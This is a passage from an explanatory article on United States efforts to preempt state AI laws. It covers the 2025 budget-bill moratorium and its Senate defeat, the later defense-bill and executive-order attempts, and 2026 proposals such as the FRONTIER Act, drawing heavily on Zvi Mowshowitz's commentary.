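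Discrimination would have stayed illegal under the moratorium. New Jersey's attorney general had already said that the state's civil rights law applies to decisions made by software. But discrimination would have become harder to prevent and harder for people to discover. An Illinois law, for example, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a study for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated that law likely to be preempted. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her will find it hard to prove that the software was biased.

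R Street advised states to write neutral laws instead. It suggested that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending." Under the bill's wording, the moratorium would probably have blocked that too, because it covered automated decision systems as well as AI, and its exception required a law to treat both the same as other systems. The state would have had to write a rule for all lenders, however they made their decisions.

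Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that, to get around part of the moratorium, the state might treat some of the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice and "leave the words 'automated decision making' out." That might work against a company that misled its customers, but probably not against one that only failed to assess its software.

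#### A duty to publish safety plans

The moratorium would also have blocked a state law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, if the state enforced that law with civil penalties. Such a law imposes a documentation requirement on AI, and the state could not extend it to a comparable non-AI product because none exists. Haykel concluded that the House text would curb laws of this type, such as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Thierer wanted that result, and wrote that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models.

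States might have been able to avoid the moratorium by using its exception for criminal penalties. The exception was not limited to deepfakes, so a state could have tried making it a crime for a developer to withhold its safety plan. Cristiano Lima-Strong of Tech Policy Press predicted that states might criminalize more AI harms for this reason. That would have been an odd result for a measure meant to lighten regulation, and legislators might have hesitated to make engineers liable to prosecution for failing to file a document.

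### Where lawyers disagreed

The moratorium's effect on privacy laws was the hardest to predict. R Street and Zweifel-Keegan expected states to lose only the AI-specific parts of their broad privacy laws. Pietragallo thought Colorado would no longer be able to enforce its residents' right to opt out of automated decisions. Haykel considered Texas's privacy act only "possibly" at risk, because a court might decide that a law mainly about personal data does not regulate AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Markup that it was reasonable to think California could keep enforcing its privacy law but risky to count on it.

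Rules on a state's own use of AI were less likely to be blocked. Haykel thought a New Hampshire law that bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public would probably survive, because it has little to do with interstate commerce. He was less sure about Maine's limits on facial recognition, which also restrict agreements with outside companies.

R Street noted that courts sometimes presume Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. This presumption could have saved some borderline laws, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies when a statute expressly overrides state law, as the moratorium did.

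These doubts make any total unreliable. Obsolete reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the moratorium, estimated that the Senate's version would probably block more than 200 state laws. Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* called the analysis preliminary and said that bans on deepfake pornography would be "all gone." Under the House-passed text, states could have kept bans that carried criminal penalties.

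### What the federal government could still have done

The moratorium would not have restricted federal agencies. R Street listed several that could apply existing law to AI, including the Food and Drug Administration for medical products, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for cars and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for lending. Federal civil rights law would still have covered biased hiring software, and Congress could have passed new AI laws.

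How much protection existing law offered depended on whether the agencies used their powers. R Street argued that they could, citing a joint statement by the heads of four enforcement agencies and a remark by Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that there was "no AI exemption" from existing law. These officials had all served under President Biden. Brookings saw less interest in consumer protection and civil rights under Trump and expected state attorneys general to become more important as a result.

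## The Byrd rule, the Senate vote and the attempts since

In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd rule, which lets any senator have non-budgetary provisions struck from a reconciliation bill. Mowshowitz wrote on 1 July that the moratorium was "obviously not about the budget" and that most people had not expected it to survive. He guessed that its sponsors were partly testing the prospects for a later attempt, and called the effort a "reconnaissance-in-force."

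### Whether the House text was budgetary

The House text was vulnerable under the Byrd rule because the ban itself did not change federal spending or revenue. For example, a decision by California to stop enforcing a deepfake law would not have affected the federal budget. The $500 million for the Commerce Department did not solve this problem, because the money did not depend on the ban.

The sponsors were likely to answer, as Zweifel-Keegan had predicted, that uniform law would help the department buy AI systems. The cost of following different state rules may raise suppliers' prices or keep some products off the market, so the department would get less for its money.

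That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the moratorium would change federal spending. The bill gave the department a fixed sum, so the moratorium would likely have affected what the department got for its $500 million, not how much it spent. Any saving would have been tiny compared with the ban's effect on every employer, lender and chatbot company in the country, and so "merely incidental" under the Byrd rule. For the same reason, the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised in 2021 against a Democratic plan to give legal status to millions of immigrants, although it would have cost the government a great deal.

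### Cruz ties the moratorium to broadband grants

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, replaced the House wording before the parliamentarian had to consider it. Under the text he released on 5 June, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Cruz proposed adding $500 million to the program.

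The condition tied the moratorium directly to the budget, because a state's choice would decide whether it received federal money. It also helped with the constitutional objection that California's legislators had raised, because Congress can usually pay a state not to regulate a subject, as long as the pressure does not amount to coercion.

MacDonough advised on 21 June that the condition could stay in the bill. Democrats then argued that it threatened the whole $42 billion, including money already promised to states, and MacDonough asked Cruz to make clear that it applied only to the new $500 million. He revised the text, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it still put the older money at risk.

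Mowshowitz wrote that the moratorium had survived "the Byrd amendment," which is true only of the Senate version. MacDonough never publicly advised on the House wording, so Mowshowitz's view that it did not belong in a budget bill was never tested. Cruz rewrote that wording, which suggests that he had doubts too.

The rewrite may also have made the moratorium much weaker. Split equally, $500 million is about $10 million a state, which California might well have given up to keep its AI laws. A poorer state with few AI laws would have found the offer more attractive. But if Cantwell was right about the older money, few states could have afforded to refuse. In his post of 1 July, Mowshowitz describes the Senate fight as one over a ban on enforcing state AI rules and doesn't mention the broadband condition.

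### The deal and the 99 to 1 vote

Cruz could keep the moratorium even if three Republicans voted to remove it. An amendment to remove it needed a majority, and a tie would defeat the amendment. If all 47 senators who sat with the Democrats voted for removal, they needed four of the 53 Republicans to join them.

Marsha Blackburn was one of the Republicans Cruz needed. The ban threatened her state's ELVIS Act, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced their five-year compromise, with its limited exemption for laws protecting children and artists. Mowshowitz was amused that Axios called this an "AI pause deal," since it would pause only state regulation. He expected companies to challenge state laws in court as too burdensome, and thought the exemption would fail to protect even children.

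Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Mowshowitz quoted the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz, who said that three Republicans were now likely to vote against the moratorium, so Cruz had to prevent further defections or find a Democrat to support him. "The night is young," Cruz told Munhoz. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist who opposed the moratorium, replied that there were already more than three.

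Blackburn then offered an amendment with Cantwell to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it before dawn on 1 July by 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Mowshowitz thought Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. President Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

### How close the fight was

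In the original ending of his post, Mowshowitz suggested that the vote was so lopsided because nobody, "not even Ted Cruz," wanted to be on record supporting the moratorium once it was sure to fail. He also raised the possibility that the senators had all agreed to give one another cover.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the moratorium, said the second explanation was right. He said Blackburn's reversal had divided Republicans just before the final vote on the budget bill, and their leaders used the amendment to reunite them. According to Chilson, the leaders wanted a 100 to 0 vote, partly to signal that it didn't reflect senators' real views, but Tillis, who had not been much involved, kept it from being unanimous. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win for opponents" and told them to adjust their expectations.

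Mowshowitz saw Chilson's account only after publishing, and rewrote his ending to include it. He said he disagreed with Chilson on many things but saw no reason to doubt him here. Chilson had denied that there was a preference cascade, in which people who privately dislike something say so once they see others doing it. Mowshowitz still thought there had been one, but now thought it was smaller and that the leaders had decided to hide the true count after it began.

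Two days later, in *AI #123*, he endorsed a similar account by Daniel Eth, another commentator on AI policy. Eth thought a substantial cascade began when the opponents passed 50 votes, and that Republican leaders then tried to reach 100. Mowshowitz also wrote there that the moratorium had come "dangerously close to passing."

In all these accounts, the moratorium's real margin of defeat was far smaller than 98 votes, which matters most for later attempts. Nobody knows the exact margin because senators' real support was never counted. But the evidence that it was close is fairly good, since Cruz was still looking for votes on Monday night and one more Republican could have decided it.

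### What Mowshowitz thought had defeated it

Catastrophic risk, Mowshowitz's own main concern, seemed to have played little part in the outcome. He wrote that "all the important opposition" came from Republicans, including some of Trump's strongest supporters. They said they feared large technology companies and were particularly worried about privacy, children, copyright, creative workers and bias against conservatives. Almost nobody spoke publicly about AI causing a catastrophe, though he named the podcaster Joe Rogan as an exception. Mowshowitz presumed that such fears had a large influence in the background, but he gave no evidence.

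His account leaves out the Democrats, who would have supplied most of the opposing votes in a contested vote. It explains only the margin, since Democrats were already opposed and the fight was over a handful of Republicans. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) also credits Blackburn with leading the effort to kill Cruz's proposal.

At least one Republican came closer to Mowshowitz's concerns than he had suggested. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill, which passed by one vote, but said in early June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. She objected on grounds of states' rights, but also because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her second objection is close to Mowshowitz's complaint about the length of the ban, though it is not a prediction of catastrophe.

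In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz cited a report from the journalist Shakeel Hashim that the American Edge Project had spent at least a million dollars promoting the moratorium, which failed anyway. Mowshowitz understood the group to be "essentially Meta." He concluded that the technology companies fighting regulation had overreached, and that everyone now knew they wanted to do whatever they liked.

#### Opposing a bad bill and passing a good one

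The result was awkward for a view Mowshowitz held about political argument. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had recently urged people who fear that AI will kill everyone to say so openly. One of his examples was SB 1047, the California safety bill. A friend who helped write it thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares replied that politicians had not understood its purpose. Cruz and JD Vance had attacked it as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and he thought the bill had encouraged that view by mainly requiring annual reports.

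Mowshowitz agreed with Soares, yet the moratorium had just lost to a coalition that hardly mentioned extinction. He explained this by distinguishing between trying to pass a good bill and trying to stop a terrible one. People trying to pass a good bill should emphasize the real reasons for it, because those reasons determine what goes into the bill, though they can also address other people's concerns. Opponents of a terrible bill can point out everything wrong with it, including problems that are not their main worry, and he saw "nothing incongruent about that." The two efforts also involve different allies, and defeating the moratorium took only a few Republicans willing to break with their party.

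A commenter on his post doubted that the episode supported this lesson. The commenter suggested that the natural conclusion was nearly the opposite, that the way to pass a good bill is to add things other people want, build a giant coalition, and use whatever arguments work, even disingenuous ones.

The commenter had a point, because the defeat of one bill is weak evidence of how to pass another. Mowshowitz's distinction explains why the episode need not count against Soares's advice, but it doesn't support the advice either. Part of the disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Mowshowitz accepted that a good bill should offer something to people with other concerns. He objected to hiding its purpose, partly because legislators who don't know what a bill is for may trade away the parts that matter.

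### The defense bill

Mowshowitz warned on 1 July that supporters might try again and that the political mood could change within months. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) traces the next attempt to reports on 17 November that House Republican leaders were considering preemption, possibly through the annual defense authorization bill. Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, according to *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges as defense policy bill moves* (Mitchell, 2025).

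Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill can be filibustered, so it normally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. But Congress passes one every year and members are reluctant to vote it down, so the sponsors could hope that opponents would accept preemption rather than block the whole bill. The sponsors had not published their text when the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) discussed the attempt. The institute thought the late move into a must-pass bill might mean that the provision would resemble the earlier moratorium.

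The opponents again came from both parties. In a letter to fellow Democrats on 20 November, Senator Markey's office (2025) cited the "bipartisan 99-1 vote" as proof that the Senate had overwhelmingly rejected the policy. If Chilson was right, the vote was poor evidence of that, but some Republicans did oppose the provision. According to The Washington Stand, they included Greene and governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress against it.

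Republican leaders confirmed on 2 December that they would leave the moratorium out, despite intense pressure from the White House, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025).

### The executive order

Trump then acted without Congress. An early draft of his executive order leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump later announced on social media that he would issue a "ONE RULE" order, arguing that a company could not be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something, StateScoop reported. He signed the order on 11 December.

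Only Congress can make the federal laws that override state ones, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explained in *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025). The president can use his existing powers to make state laws harder to keep. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, therefore overstated the order's effect by describing it as blocking states from enacting and enforcing AI rules.

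Trump used two such powers. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks. The second resembles Cruz's June plan, but this time Congress had not voted for the condition. *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, a supportive commentary, presented the order as a way to slow the flood of state laws "without overreaching." Its title describes the strategy fairly, since a state could keep its law but might have to pay for lawyers and lose a grant.

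The order also called for a federal law and said the administration's proposal should leave alone state laws on children's safety, one of the subjects on which Blackburn's deal had failed. The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." EPIC called it "light on protection," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

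On 1 July 2026, a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a conflicting state law even though Congress never expressly said so. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Courts would ultimately decide whether a state law was preempted, and the policy statement would not bind them.

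Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI act, but the state replaced it before any court could rule. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies mainly on notices to consumers and, in EPIC's view, drops many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had been unhappy with the original act since he signed it in 2024.

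The executive measures put pressure on state rules without supplying federal ones, the feature Mowshowitz objected to most in 2025. They are less drastic than the moratorium, because a state willing to bear the cost can keep enforcing its law unless a court stops it.

### The FRONTIER Act

In 2026, proposals in Congress paired preemption with federal rules. Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium a year earlier, released a draft in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes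 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte introduced a fuller version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would give larger developers more duties than smaller ones, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

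The bill's preemption is far narrower than the moratorium's. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for their own purchases, and rules for businesses and people who use AI. Illinois could therefore keep requiring employers to tell workers about hiring software.

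In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz described the bill as essentially a federal version of two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and called it "at least a real attempt." He had not yet read the whole bill and said he could not judge whether it was worthwhile without a detailed analysis.

His main reservation was that the preemption had become permanent, and he wrote that "we would need to get a lot in return" for it. He doubted that the bill offered enough, because many of its requirements were not very binding and it did not make developers keep catastrophic risk below any particular level.

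He also worried about enforcement. The bill would give that job to an under secretary of commerce and leave out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's existing AI testing body. If the under secretary had no interest in a case, or the office was not yet running, nobody could act against a developer that ignored its own published safety plan, because the states would have lost the power to enforce their own rules. For that developer, the result would be much like the moratorium, despite the federal law.

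A supporter of the bill could reply that companies will not accept federal duties if a later Congress might let the state rules return. That explains why the industry wants state rules blocked permanently. The supporter could also say that any regulator can neglect its work, but that is a reason to let someone else enforce the rules too, and a bill could give state attorneys general that power.

In the same post, Mowshowitz supported a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. He was glad that the bill had no preemption clause.

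### Where preemption stands

In September 2026 senators were also negotiating a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block a release goes well beyond the transparency rules that Mowshowitz had called a bare minimum in 2025. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. In October a reported bill from John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, still seemed far from a deal. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the new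 Congress in January.

By late November, after a year of executive action, Congress had still passed no statute overriding state AI laws, and Democrats had won the House and would take control in January. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would switch the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption," under which federal law would set a minimum, states could enforce anything more protective, and federal law would override weaker state laws. This is close to what the National Conference of State Legislatures had asked for in 2025. It would also ease Mowshowitz's worry about an idle federal regulator, at least in states with stronger laws.

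A floor can be difficult to apply. If federal law required audits and an incident report within three days, while a state required a report within one day but no audits, a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Companies would also face different rules in different states, which the moratorium's sponsors had set out to prevent.

Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected members to want heavy regulation and the administration to resist it. Londono hoped the two would settle on light federal rules.
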